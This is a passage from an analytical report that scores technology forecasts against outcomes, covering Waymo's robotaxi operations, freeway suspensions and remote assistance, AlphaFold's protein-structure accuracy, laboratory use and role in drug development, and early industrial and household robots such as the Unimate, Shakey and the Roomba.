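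California's filings are better evidence than these announcements because the state requires them and the company cannot choose when to publish. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier, but July and August were weak, and the quarter's total was 3% below the previous quarter's.

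Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California that quarter, 47.9% of them without a rider, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard suggests several explanations, including that the fleet was growing faster than demand and that cars were preparing for new areas. Some empty driving is normal in ride-hailing. When the transport researcher Alejandro Henao drove for Uber and Lyft around Denver in 2016, about 41% of his miles were empty, so Waymo's share was only somewhat worse.

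The service almost certainly loses money. Alphabet reports Waymo's results within a division called Other Bets, which had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division includes other businesses, so outsiders cannot calculate Waymo's loss per ride. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. Such sums can keep a service running for years, so Waymo's survival so far does not prove that the business is viable.

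Its competitors in the United States are much smaller. Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat. In October Musk said the Austin fleet would reach 500 by the end of the year, but by November he was saying it would double. He also named six more metropolitan areas, but according to Brooks, Tesla wasn't operating its service in any of them at the end of the year. In mid-2026 Brooks still described Tesla's taxis as having a person inside or in a car following behind. Brooks is a harsh critic of Musk and also dismisses his plans for humanoid robots, so operating records would be better evidence if Tesla published comparable ones.

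Zoox, owned by Amazon, has built a vehicle without a steering wheel. At the start of 2026 the company was giving free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco to people who had applied. Brooks estimated it was about two years behind Waymo. By the middle of the year it had expanded in San Francisco, but he thought it was still not really open to the public.

Companies outside the United States provide about half of the world's robotaxi rides, and the Chinese operators come closest to Waymo in volume. Baidu's Apollo Go began charging for rides with no one in the driver's seat in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. In late October 2025, Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week, the level Waymo had reached six months earlier. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in several Chinese cities.

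### The freeway suspensions of 2026

Waymo started offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and had to stop twice within a year. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo took its cars off the freeways the next day and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. According to its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or may not have recognised the construction zone at all.

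A recall here is a formal safety notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Waymo owns the cars and can change their software remotely, so none has to go to a garage. Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, counts this as the fleet's sixth recall. An earlier one, in May, concerned cars that drove into flooded roads. SFist (2026) reported that, a day before announcing the freeway suspension, Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather.

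It is unclear exactly when the freeway service resumed. The recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* gives 25 June as the date the cars returned to freeways, while Hubbard puts it at the end of July. The cars may have driven there for a month without passengers.

The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo car to slow it down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according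 to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, which Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars kept driving on city streets.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo announced it before finishing the remedy. The other covers junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and something then briefly hid the officer from view (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole fleet.

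The same thing had happened with school buses, which drivers must not pass while the bus's red lights are flashing. Waymo updated its software in late 2025, but Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix. In both cases the engineers thought they had solved the problem but had solved only some versions of it. It is therefore sensible to wait for a few months of driving before believing a company's claim that it has fixed a rare mistake.

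None of this means that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the closed freeway lanes and, by its own comparison, its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have over the same distance. Showing that a fleet also causes fewer deaths takes an enormous number of test miles. The filings for California are also favorable to Waymo. It reported 201 collisions in the third quarter, including the slightest contact, down from 291 in the second, although its cars drove 18% further.

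Unlike human drivers, the cars all run the same software, so they can all make the same mistake at once. Seven human drivers would be unlikely to enter the same closed lanes on one day unless they were following each other. An average crash rate doesn't show this risk, so regulators may reasonably worry about it more than the average suggests.

### Remote helpers and the meaning of driverless

Brooks thinks robotaxis have not fulfilled the promise executives made ten years ago, however many people ride in them. He argues that the executives promised cars that would drive themselves, but Waymo's cars depend on three groups of people. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote helpers look through a car's cameras and give it instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers earn about $20 for tasks like closing a door that a passenger left open.

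Brooks watched an empty Waymo try three times to squeeze past a delivery truck outside his house in San Francisco. The truck was parked on the steep street with a nine-foot load sticking out at the back, and Brooks stood in the car's way. After a pause, the car turned around in two stages and left. Brooks inferred that a person had finally told it where to go. That seems likely, although he could not see who or what made the decision.

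How often remote helpers intervene matters more than whether they do so at all. Brooks writes that they are believed to intervene every few miles. That may have been true of Cruise, whose cars needed an intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles, as the New York Times reported in November 2023. It does not fit Waymo's filings. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 206 miles. A ride averages 4.25 miles, so if stops are as common with passengers as without, about one ride in 48 includes one (4.25 ÷ 206 ≈ 0.021). The count may leave out requests that a helper answers while the car is still moving, so the true rate of contact could be higher. It would have to be dozens of times higher to match Brooks's figure.

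Remote helpers also do little work per ride on average. If each stop takes a helper five minutes, which is only a guess, California's 4.08 million rides that quarter needed about 12 seconds of remote help each, whereas a taxi driver works for the whole trip. Brooks expects the intervention rate to decide whether robotaxis make money, but at this rate remote help looks like a minor expense. The cars, depots, cleaning and empty miles probably cost far more.

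The average number of requests for help is misleading when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut across San Francisco turned off the traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that this was safe. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day and sent so many requests at once that the helpers could not keep up. Waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo paused the service. In Q3 2026, Waymo's whole California fleet averaged about 1,760 assisted stops a day, so a large blackout in one city could produce several days' worth of requests in a few hours.

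Waymo said it would reduce the need for these checks and train more police officers and firefighters to deal with its cars, on top of the more than 25,000 it had already trained. Brooks objects that this gives public employees extra work during a disaster, when they have the least time for it. He is right that work like this should count as human backup even though it does not appear in the company's accounts.

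Defenders of robotaxis can reply that remote advice is not driving. The engineering body SAE, whose levels Ford used in its 2016 announcement, distinguishes between steering a car remotely and only giving it information when it is stuck. Under SAE's 2021 definitions, a car that receives such advice can still count as level 4. SAE added that wording after most of the executives had made their forecasts, so it does not prove what they meant. But nobody who promised a driverless taxi in 2016 seems to have promised that it would operate without staff to look after it.

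Brooks's own products show how hard it is to decide what counts as autonomous. He says his company's warehouse robots work without remote operators, but that anyone in the warehouse can grab a robot and redirect it. The customer's workers can therefore provide help that Waymo has to supply itself. A fair scorer would call both the robots and Waymo's cars autonomous within limits and record who helps them.

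Another of his criticisms, from 2023, is stronger. He argued that the forecasts had led people to expect cars that would replace human drivers one for one on unchanged roads, which stopped them from discussing how to equip roads for the new vehicles. He thinks self-driving cars could have arrived much sooner with such changes. The accidents of 2026 give this some support, since the cars could have detected lane closures from a reliable electronic signal at every construction zone. But road authorities would have had to pay for the signals, and companies that waited for them might have had nothing to sell for even longer.

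### Volume and verdicts

Waymo's half a million rides a week in 2026 are still a small part of ride-hailing. Lyft alone provided about 828 million rides in 2024, or 16 million a week, mostly in the United States, so Waymo's volume is about 3% of Lyft's. Uber is several times larger than Lyft in the United States, so Waymo probably provides around 1% of American ride-hailing trips, far below the threshold of a tenth for large-scale use. In San Francisco, however, the data firm YipitData estimated that Waymo already had more than a quarter of the market within its service area in April 2025, so robotaxis have reached large-scale use in at least one city.

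Waymo's early forecasts were no better than the carmakers'. In March 2018 it announced plans to put up to 20,000 Jaguars into service by 2022, enough for a million trips a day. In May 2025 it had 1,500. Its shorter-term forecasts have been more reliable. It promised service in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and delivered both. It then planned to go from five cities to ten in 2026, and by October it was in 15. A later plan to add more than 20 cities in 2026 looks out of reach.

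| Declaration | Deadline | Class in December 2026 | What people got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars | September 2017 | Late | Public driverless rides from October 2020 |
| Musk, 2015: complete autonomy | December 2017 | Delivered in narrower form | Software that drives while the owner supervises |
| Ford, 2016: a high-volume level 4 vehicle | End of 2021 | Not yet | No such vehicle |
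| Zimmer, 2016: most Lyft rides | September 2021 | Delivered in narrower form | Some self-driving cars on Lyft's app in a few cities |
| Zimmer, 2016: private car ownership all but over in major cities | End of 2025 | Not yet | No such change |
| General Motors, 2017: driverless fleets in dense cities | End of 2019 | Late, then withdrawn | Paid Cruise rides from June 2022 until late 2023 |
| Waymo, 2018: up to a million trips a day | End of 2022 | Delivered in narrower form | Over half a million trips a week |
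| Waymo: a million paid rides a week | End of 2026 | Open | Over half a million in November |

All seven declarations whose deadlines have passed were premature. Brin's is the most debatable case because he said only that people would experience the technology, and by his deadline a few hundred were riding in the cars with an employee at the wheel. If that counts, he was on time for a small trial. But these rides were supervised tests, so routine use is better dated from 2020, a lag of eight years. Musk kept making promises, including one in April 2019 of more than a million robotaxis the following year. A tally of the whole field should count his promises as one declaration, as with Gates's forecasts about speech.

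The target in the last row, a million rides a week by the end of 2026, was ambitious from the start. To reach it, Waymo had to double its volume in nine months, although the previous doubling had taken eleven, and it then lost its freeway service twice. FutureSearch expects Alphabet to report about 650,000 rides a week in early 2027 and gives a one in ten chance of a figure above 880,000. If that forecast is right, the target will count as premature, even though the service will have grown by more than half in a year.

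## Protein structure prediction: fast use in laboratories, slow arrival of medicines

If AlphaFold gets a protein's shape wrong, a laboratory may waste a few weeks, but nobody is immediately hurt. Biologists could therefore use the program as soon as they had access to it, without the years of supervised testing that driverless cars needed. Medicines take much longer because drug companies have to test them on people first.

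In a cell, a protein's chain of amino acids folds by itself, sometimes within milliseconds. In his speech accepting the 1972 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, Christian Anfinsen proposed that the sequence of amino acids should fully determine the final shape. If so, a computer could in principle calculate the shape from the sequence. It could not do this by trying every possible shape, since Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ of them.

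Scientists measure a protein's shape in experiments, often by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein, and a single shape can take years. In 2020, the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, held about 170,000 entries, while biologists had catalogued 180 million protein sequences, according to Google DeepMind. That is about one structure for every thousand sequences.

### How CASP scores a prediction

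John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded the CASP contest in 1994. Each round covers around 100 proteins, and experimenters may still be measuring some of the structures while the teams predict them. *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* explains that the assessors don't know which team made which prediction. Teams can't pick convenient cases the way Garvin did for the 1954 translation demonstration.

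The main score is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted chain over the measured one and work out what percentage of the amino acids lie close to their correct positions. They do this for four distances, 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, and take the average, according to *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

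An ångström (Å) is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. A prediction scores 89.5 if it places 70% of a protein's amino acids within 1 Å of the right position, 90% within 2 Å, 98% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å. Moult informally regards a score of about 90 as competitive with experiments, so a prediction can get close to that level with 30% of its amino acids more than 1 Å out of place.

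### The result of 2020

DeepMind won the 2018 CASP contest with its first AlphaFold, then replaced it with a completely different model, AlphaFold 2. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT of 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest group of proteins. It scored above 90 on about two thirds of the targets. CASP noted that the remaining differences at that level are about as large as experimental errors.

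*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone in the contest was 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method. These figures leave out the worst-placed 5% of each chain, which lowers the error for every method. AlphaFold 2 also worked on ordinary proteins outside the contest, with some loss of accuracy. On 3,144 newer protein chains without close relatives in its training data, the median error was 1.46 Å. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) gives an error of 2.3 Å on recent structures when the worst 5% is included.

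AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure without simulating how the chain folds. It first searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences. If two positions in the chain have tended to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one upsets the fit until the other changes too. A neural network uses such clues to fill in a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and revises the table many times. The network uses attention, the mechanism behind Google's neural translation. It also compares the three pairs formed by any three amino acids, since their distances have to form a possible triangle. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 10 Å apart.

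A second part of the network treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece and moves and turns the pieces until they form a shape that fits the table. The program then feeds the result back to the beginning and repeats the process. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. DeepMind trained the program on the roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, which came from decades of laboratory work.

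Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said this came decades earlier than many specialists had expected. Speech researchers had also been slow to foresee the switch to neural networks. Zhou, Litfin and Zhan (2023) argue in *3 = 1 + 2* that there had been signs of it, because earlier protein programs had already become much better at predicting the distances between amino acids and the local angles of the chain.

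### What "solved" meant

The organisers were fairly careful in 2020. In their press release, Andriy Kryshtafovych called the problem "largely solved for single proteins" and said the next step was complexes, in which several proteins work together. DeepMind listed other open questions, including how proteins interact with DNA and with small molecules, which include most drugs. MIT Technology Review's headline, *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020), left out these limits. Within days, Curry (2020), a structural biologist, objected on his blog to the claim that DeepMind had solved protein folding.

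AlphaFold 2 predicts only the final shape of a folded protein. Biologists also want to know how the chain folds, how the finished protein moves, and how its shape changes when something binds to it. Jumper and colleagues claimed only the "structure prediction component" of the folding problem. For a protein that switches between several shapes, AlphaFold usually finds the one with the lowest energy and misses the others, according to *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold*. This is a serious limitation for research on proteins that work by switching shapes.

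Zhou and colleagues also object that AlphaFold 2 uses a whole family of related sequences, whereas a protein chain in a cell folds without them. This matters in practice for proteins with few known relatives, though the program sometimes predicts their structures well. DeepMind reported an accurate prediction for ORF8, a coronavirus protein with very few known relatives.

Specialists still disagreed in 2022 about whether the problem was solved. That year one group published *Structural biology is solved—now what?* and another published *The protein-folding problem: not yet solved*. CASP moved on to harder tasks. By 2024 it covered alternative shapes, proteins bound to small molecules, and RNA, according to the keywords of *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025).

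The organisers' claim about single proteins scores "on time" because it was already true when they made it. The claim that DeepMind had solved protein folding scores "delivered in narrower form" and counts as premature.

### Use in laboratories

Some biologists benefited before the program was public. Andrei Lupas, a CASP assessor, said in the 2020 announcement that AlphaFold's models had let his group solve a protein structure it had been stuck on for almost a decade. In mid-2021 DeepMind released the code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a free database of predicted structures for the proteins of humans and several much-studied organisms. *Where to From Here?* describes both releases. In July 2022 DeepMind expanded the database to about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known.

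The lag to routine use was therefore about eight months. Whether AlphaFold reached large-scale use depends on what one counts. If the task is to give a known sequence a shape, it passed a tenth of the volume almost at once, because the database has more than a thousand predicted structures for every measured one. But a prediction is not really in use if nobody looks at it. The Nobel committee, which awarded Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind half of the 2024 chemistry prize, counted more than two million users in 190 countries. That is a lot for such a specialised tool, but fewer than the tens of millions in the general threshold.

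One of the main uses of AlphaFold has been to speed up the experiments it might have replaced. When a protein crystal scatters X-rays, they form a pattern of spots. A detector records how bright each spot is but not the timing of the waves, called the phase, which is needed to reconstruct the protein. Crystallographers often use phases calculated from a similar structure as a first guess. If no similar structure existed, they used to need extra experiments, but now they can start with an AlphaFold prediction. By 2024 both major software packages for this work could import predictions directly, according to *AlphaFold two years on*, a review by Google DeepMind staff.

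Terwilliger and colleagues tried this on 215 structures from a six-month period, all of a kind that had needed the extra experiments. Their automatic procedure started from AlphaFold predictions and reached a good fit to the data for 102 structures (47%). This is better evidence of usefulness than a count of database visits, because the researchers compared the finished structures with real measurements.

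The effect on research output is harder to determine. A 2025 analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Some of the difference may arise because productive laboratories tend to adopt new tools early. The result at least suggests that AlphaFold has not replaced experimenters.

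### Where experiments are still needed

After the 2020 contest, the CASP organisers suggested that some of AlphaFold's apparent errors might be errors in the experimental structures. This was plausible because crystallographers have to interpret blurred regions of their data, but comparing a prediction with the published structure cannot show which is wrong.

Terwilliger and colleagues therefore checked both the predictions and the published structures against X-ray data. For each of the 102 proteins, they had a map of where the electrons were in the crystal, calculated without using the published structure. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with these maps, compared with 0.86 for the published structures. Part of the mismatch arose because AlphaFold had bent the whole protein slightly or put its sections at the wrong angle to each other, but correcting for such distortions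 raised the average correlation only to 0.67. Where a prediction and a published structure disagreed, the published structure was usually right.

The confidence scores help users find the less reliable parts of a prediction, but they don't guarantee accuracy. The last row of the table compares measured structures of the same protein in two different crystals, which shows how much difference to expect from natural flexibility.

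| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Amino acids more than 2 Å out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The sample was also easier to predict than human proteins in general. AlphaFold's confidence was above 90 for 86% of the amino acids in the sample, but it is above 90 for only 36% of those in human proteins and below 70 for 42%. If the error rates in the table applied to all human proteins, about 42% of amino acids would be more than 2 Å out of place (0.36 × 10% + 0.22 × 28% + 0.42 × 77%), compared with 13% in the sample. This estimate probably makes the program look worse than it is, because many low-confidence stretches have no fixed shape for an experiment to find.

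Drug designers care most about side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the backbone and often touch the drug. Among side chains that AlphaFold placed with at least moderate confidence, 20% differed from the published structure and 7% clearly contradicted the X-ray data. Errors were just as common among the amino acids that experimenters chose to discuss in their papers, usually because those amino acids do something important.

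Biologists also need experiments to see what a protein looks like with a drug, a metal ion or a chemical modification attached, since AlphaFold 2 does not account for these. In 2020, DeepMind hoped the program would be especially helpful for proteins embedded in cell membranes, which are very hard to crystallise. *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold* still lists these proteins as a problem for the program.

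Read, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, also call AlphaFold's impact transformative and argue for continued experiments. Randy Read is an author of both papers, so they are not independent opinions. Crystallographers also have an interest in continued experiments, but the measurements are still convincing.

### From a shape to a medicine

DeepMind's 2020 announcement quoted Arthur Levinson, a former head of the drug company Genentech, who thought such methods held much promise for speeding up drug discovery. Developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Researchers have to choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and find a molecule that binds to it tightly. The molecule also has to reach the right part of the body, leave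 other proteins alone and not poison the patient. After tests in the laboratory and in animals, the company runs three phases of human trials and then applies for approval.

AlphaFold 2 helps mainly with an early step in drug development, determining the target protein's structure. If that step normally takes three of the 15 years, a perfect and instant prediction would shorten the process by a fifth. Three years is a high estimate, because experimenters have already measured the structures of many popular targets. The prediction would not help with the much more common problem of a drug that hits its target but doesn't make the patient better.

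Later programs do more of the work of drug discovery. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that Hassabis founded within Alphabet in 2021, described a system that more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of how molecules fit into proteins. The system also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, which helps chemists decide which molecules are worth making (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026). Isomorphic wrote of bridging the gap between structure prediction and real drug discovery.

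Hassabis gave the clearest deadline in January 2025, when he told an audience at Davos that he hoped Isomorphic Labs would be testing drugs designed with AI in "clinical trials by the end of the year" (Bloomberg Law, *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year*, 2025). He also said the company was working on cutting drug discovery from a decade or more to "weeks or months". That July, its president, Colin Murdoch, said it was preparing for human trials (Nolan, *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI*, 2025).

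No trial had begun by January 2026, when Hassabis moved the date to the end of that year (Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026)). In May he said he "misspoke" in 2025 and had meant preclinical trials, which come before tests on people, according to Quartz. That may be true, but the correction came sixteen months after the statement and more than four months after the deadline. A scorer should judge the prediction by his original words, as with Hinton's forecast about radiologists.

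On 17 November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another $5 billion from investors, bringing its total to $7.7 billion. It reported good preclinical results and said the money would help move its first drugs "towards clinical trials". Six weeks before the second deadline, it still did not report that anyone had taken one of its drugs.

### The AI drugs already in trials

Other companies are further ahead, but the drugs closest to approval owe nothing to AlphaFold 2. This is clear from the dates alone.

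| Drug | What the software did | Did it use AlphaFold 2? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Physics simulation and machine learning helped Nimbus design the molecule | No, human trials began before the code came out | US decision due in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib, for a lung disease | Insilico's software helped choose the target and design the molecule | No, Insilico had picked the molecule by February 2021 | Encouraging small phase 2 trial, published in 2025 |
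| VRG50635, for the nerve disease ALS | Verge Genomics used AI to identify the candidate | No sign that it did | Failed to get beyond an early trial |

No AI-discovered drug had full approval from the FDA, the American regulator, by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. If the FDA approves zasocitinib, newspapers will probably call it the first AI drug. That label is disputed, according to the tracker, because companies use it whether AI did one step or all of them. Zasocitinib's approval would not count towards the AlphaFold declaration, because a different method produced the drug.

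The best early evidence for AlphaFold itself is a project by Insilico and the University of Toronto, published in 2023. The researchers used AlphaFold's prediction to look for a molecule that would bind to CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer whose shape nobody had measured. Within 30 days of choosing the target, they had found one that bound, after making only seven compounds. That is fast, but a first molecule that binds is still years away from being a drug that doctors can prescribe.

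Bilodeau reports that AI drugs have done better than others in phase 1, but that the advantage may not last. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 completed phase 1 trials succeeded, but only 4 of 10 in phase 2. The usual success rates are about 70% and 33%, according to FDA figures that the tracker reproduces. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose, so AI may be helping companies design molecules that the body tolerates well. Ten phase 2 trials are far too few to show whether those molecules also treat disease better.

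The result of November 2020 thus gets very different verdicts depending on which use people had in mind.

| Declaration | Deadline | Class in December 2026 | What people got |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP, 2020: largely solved for single proteins | None needed | On time | Accurate shapes for most test proteins |
| Headlines, 2020: protein folding solved | None needed | Delivered in narrower form | Final shapes, without the folding process or most movement |
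| DeepMind, 2020: a core tool for biologists | November 2030 | On time | Free predictions from mid-2021 |
| DeepMind and CASP, 2020: faster drugs, a possible revolution in medical research | November 2030 | Open | Faster early research, no approved drug |
| Hassabis, 2025: drugs in clinical trials | End of 2025 | Not yet | Preclinical tests |
| Hassabis, 2026: first clinical trials | End of 2026 | Open | No trial announced by 17 November |

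The fourth row will be hard to score because nobody in 2020 said how much faster drug discovery would become. A reasonable test is whether doctors can prescribe a medicine that researchers found with the help of a predicted structure. By the FDA's figures, the three phases of clinical trials take two to six and a half years in total, if the FDA's "several months" means six. Review adds about another year. A drug that entered trials in January 2027 could reach patients between early 2030 and the middle of 2034, so only a very quick one would meet the November 2030 deadline.

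At the usual rates, about one drug in sixteen passes all three phases of clinical trials (0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275 ≈ 0.064). If Isomorphic started trials of five drugs and their outcomes were independent, the probability that at least one would eventually pass all three phases would be about 28%. Better molecules could raise these odds considerably, but the first good evidence of that will come from phase 2.

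## Robotics before the humanoid boom: factory arms, household robots and Baxter

A factory that buys a robot arm has to fit it with a tool, arrange for parts to arrive in the same place every time and train people to repair it, whereas biologists could start using AlphaFold by downloading a file. This extra work slowed the spread of robots even when they worked as their makers had promised.

### The Unimate

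George Devol, who invented the first industrial robot, applied for a patent on a programmable arm in 1954. The patent was granted in June 1961, and the robot went into use that year. *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller, 1981) quotes the patent's stated aim, "Universal Automation", which Devol shortened to "Unimation". The patent covered only work that repeats in cycles, but within that limit the machine was meant to be general-purpose.

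General Motors installed a Unimate at its plant in Trenton, New Jersey, in 1961. The arm weighed 4,000 pounds and cost $25,000, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Assembly Magazine's *Happy 'Big 5-0' Robot!* (2011) says it unloaded red-hot door and window handles from a die-casting press, which forces molten metal into a mould. History of Information's *George Devol Invents Unimate, the First Industrial Robot* says the arm also welded parts onto car bodies, but this is probably a mix-up. The Henry Ford, the museum that owns the machine, mentions only unloading in *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*, and Assembly Magazine says General Motors was using Unimates for spot welding in 1967.

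A magnetic drum inside the Unimate stored 200 sets of positions, along with signals that kept the arm synchronized with the machines around it. Once an operator had recorded the positions, the arm repeated them. It could not sense the castings it handled, but it did not need to because the press left identical pieces in the same place each time.

Few companies bought factory robots at first. Ayres and Miller put the number of robots in the United States at 200 in 1970 and 4,000 in 1980, which is growth of about 35% a year from a tiny base. Six firms owned almost 30% of the robots. Unimation, which made the Unimate, had its first profitable year in 1975. In 1980 a Ford manufacturing director said "We've moved slowly in this area" and expected to need many more technicians to run and maintain the machines (Tedium, 2018).

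Japanese companies adopted robots faster. Kawasaki Robotics, which built Unimates in Japan, had shipped 1,000 of them by May 1980. At the start of 1981, Japan had over 11,000 robots by the American definition, nearly three times the American total, and about 77,000 by its own broader definition. The 1991 US government report *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* explains that Japan, Sweden and West Germany were short of workers, whereas American manufacturers could hire unskilled people for less than a robot cost. Many American factories also had old machinery that was hard to connect to robots.

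The arms could do only a few jobs. Ayres and Miller write that they were useful where engineers could remove practically all the variation from the workplace. Picking a standard part out of a bin is trivial for a person but was extremely hard for a robot, which had to find the part, detect whether its grip was right and correct it if not. No commercial robot in 1981 had a sense of touch beyond the simplest on-off switches. A child could follow the instruction to put a nut on a screw, but a robot needed every detail spelled out, including how to hold the screw.

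Breakdowns added to the cost. Robots on sale in 1980 ran for an average of 400 hours between failures. At that rate, a welding line with 28 robots, like the one General Motors opened in Lordstown, Ohio, in 1970, would have a breakdown about every 14 hours (400 ÷ 28).

### Shakey and the forecast Minsky disputed

Between 1966 and 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled cabinet with a television camera, a range finder and bump sensors. It had no arm and could only push things, but it could plan how to carry out an instruction such as moving a block into another room, which no Unimate could do.

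Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, started from the goal and looked for an action that would achieve it. If that action had a condition, meeting it became the next goal. For example, Shakey had to be beside a block to push it through a doorway, so the program first planned a route to the block. The researchers made the robot's surroundings easy to see, with plain walls, dark baseboards and large painted blocks.

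On 20 November 1970 Life magazine introduced the robot Shakey as the "first electronic person". The journalist, Brad Darrach, wrote that it could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, even though it needed specially prepared rooms. He also quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Other researchers told Darrach that fifteen years was more likely.

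Minsky denied having said this, and there seems to be no recording to settle the matter. It is therefore best to count the forecast as Life's declaration and to assess Minsky's own judgement by his 1967 textbook, where he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". That is also optimistic, but it allows perhaps three times as long.

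The magazine's forecast had failed by November 1978, and the fifteen-year version by 1985. As of 2026, part of the forecast has come true. Hundreds of millions of people use language models that can discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, but nobody sells a robot that can go into an unfamiliar garage and grease a car.

Shakey also showed how hard it is for a robot to recover from mistakes. Its wheels slipped, so its estimate of its position drifted until it corrected the error by looking for a landmark. The researchers later added a program that checked after each action whether the conditions for the rest of the plan still held. If someone had moved a block, Shakey could repeat a step or make a new plan. This approach works when the worst outcome is a block in the wrong place, but a robot hand can drop, jam or break an object and may not be able to undo the damage.

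### A robot in every home

In a January 2007 Scientific American article called "A Robot in Every Home", Bill Gates compared robotics with the personal computer business of the mid-1970s and imagined robots becoming "a nearly ubiquitous part of our day-to-day lives". He expected many to be so specialised that people would not call them robots, and thought they would probably give old people physical help and even companionship. He set no date, but reported that a South Korean ministry hoped to have a robot in every home there by 2013.

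Gates was right about specialised machines, although the most successful one, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was already on sale. iRobot, the company Brooks co-founded, had launched it in 2002 for about $200. The early models moved in spirals, followed walls, and turned in a new direction when they bumped into something, while sensors underneath kept them from falling down stairs. They had no map of the room and covered most of the floor by crossing it many times.

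A floor-cleaning robot can make many mistakes and still be useful. If a Roomba misses a patch of dust, it will probably find it the next day, and if it gets stuck under the sofa, its owner pulls it out. The owner provides this human backup at no cost to the manufacturer. The robot also never has to pick up objects, so its designers avoided the problem of grasping.

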